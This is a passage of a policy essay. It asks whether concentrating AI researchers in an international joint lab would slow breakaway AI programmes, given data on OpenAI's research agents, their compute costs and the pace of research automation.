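| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Among broader categories, they succeeded in 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Part of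 the improvement since March may reflect a change in which tasks researchers hand over.

These agents lower n, the number of people a breakaway programme needs, though nobody has measured by how much. OpenAI's survey offers a crude guide. If the agents can do the work of 40% of a team, a programme that would need 150 people without them could manage with 90. In the invented example it can find only 50, so it would still be understaffed. But the joint lab would now have to hold more than 82% of the world's qualified people, instead of 70%, to keep it that way.

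So far, agents replace some kinds of staff much better than others. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* reports that in one OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. But when OpenAI asked who had come up with the main ideas behind its GPT-6 Astra model, researchers credited people with all of them. Some researchers who worked on pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, said they had developed ideas in conversation with an agent. Researchers also complain that agents lack judgement about which experiments are worth running.

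A breakaway programme could therefore use agents to replace engineers, whom it could have found fairly easily anyway, but not experienced leaders, who are the hardest to find. If a joint lab concentrated on hiring leaders, today's agents would threaten it less than the fall in n suggests. That may change, and one OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

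Agents also need compute. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the company's list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth. Over 250 working days, the median rate comes to about $600,000 a year per person and the $23,000 rate to $5.75 million. If all 90 people in the smaller breakaway programme used agents at the median rate, they would cost $54 million a year. At the higher rate, they would cost about $520 million. A programme that ran downloaded models on its own chips would avoid these prices, but would have fewer chips left for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

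OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), called compute "another gating factor for progress" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Automation therefore makes outsiders less dependent on the researchers a joint lab would try to keep from them, and more constrained by their supply of chips.

### Does automation help outsiders or the leader?

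Some people would conclude that gathering researchers in one lab is becoming pointless. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that once artificial researchers are as capable as human ones, a developer can do more research by adding compute instead of staff. A breakaway state with plenty of chips could then manage without the researchers the joint lab had hired. It would not need the best models either. Open-weight models that lag by seven months would have given outsiders in October roughly the agents that OpenAI had in March, and will give them today's agents by the summer of 2027.

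The same figures can support the opposite conclusion. OpenAI's March agents completed half as many of the shorter tasks as its October agents, so a lag of only seven months could leave outsiders with much weaker agents. The lab with the best unreleased models would have the best artificial researchers, and if it also had the most chips, it could run the most of them. It would then improve its models faster and extend its lead.

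Whether a lead would keep growing in this way depends on how much better models speed up research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would accelerate without more people or chips if the product of three quantities were greater than 1: the return to research effort (about 1), the increase in research productivity from a one-point improvement in a model's ability on Epoch AI's index, and the response of ability to better algorithms (about 6.5). Each point of ability must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, although it has been rising. On these figures, better models do not yet speed up research enough for the lead to keep growing in this way.

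A shortage of experiments could also stop runaway progress. Whitfill and Wu show that if compute and researchers can't replace each other, even unlimited artificial researchers would produce runaway progress only if each discovery made the next one easier, which they think is implausible. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI should take over research tasks from people. It leaves out the compute needed for experiments but acknowledges that this compute could be the bottleneck.

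Brundage accepts that some abilities may be dangerous once they reach a fixed level. Even a growing lead would not protect the world from these, and it matters less for them than how quickly n is falling for everyone.

### How long concentrating talent would be useful

Once governments control compute, concentrating talent can still help, but less than supporters of the brain drain argument might hope. It would have the most effect on a programme that had some chips and was trying to use them more efficiently, and little effect on one with so few chips that its staff were waiting to use them. Because σ is uncertain, it is impossible to tell where the boundary between these cases lies.

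Concentrating talent could also protect the joint lab's models if it kept the people with access to them in one well-guarded place. As AI agents take over more of the research, a breakaway programme with enough chips could increasingly use thousands of copies of a stolen model in place of human researchers. One defector who brought the weights might then help it more than 100 who brought only their experience.

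AI programmes will probably need fewer and fewer people. OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated research intern, which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company may miss that date, and its definition of an automated researcher may be generous. But a joint lab that wanted to exploit the scarcity of human researchers would have to open while they were still scarce and necessary.

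In the invented example, the lab starves the breakaway programme of talent until the programme can manage with its 50 candidates instead of 150 people. That would take about five years if automation reduced the number needed by a fifth each year, or about 19 months if it halved the number each year. Governments might well need longer than 19 months just to agree on a joint lab and open it.
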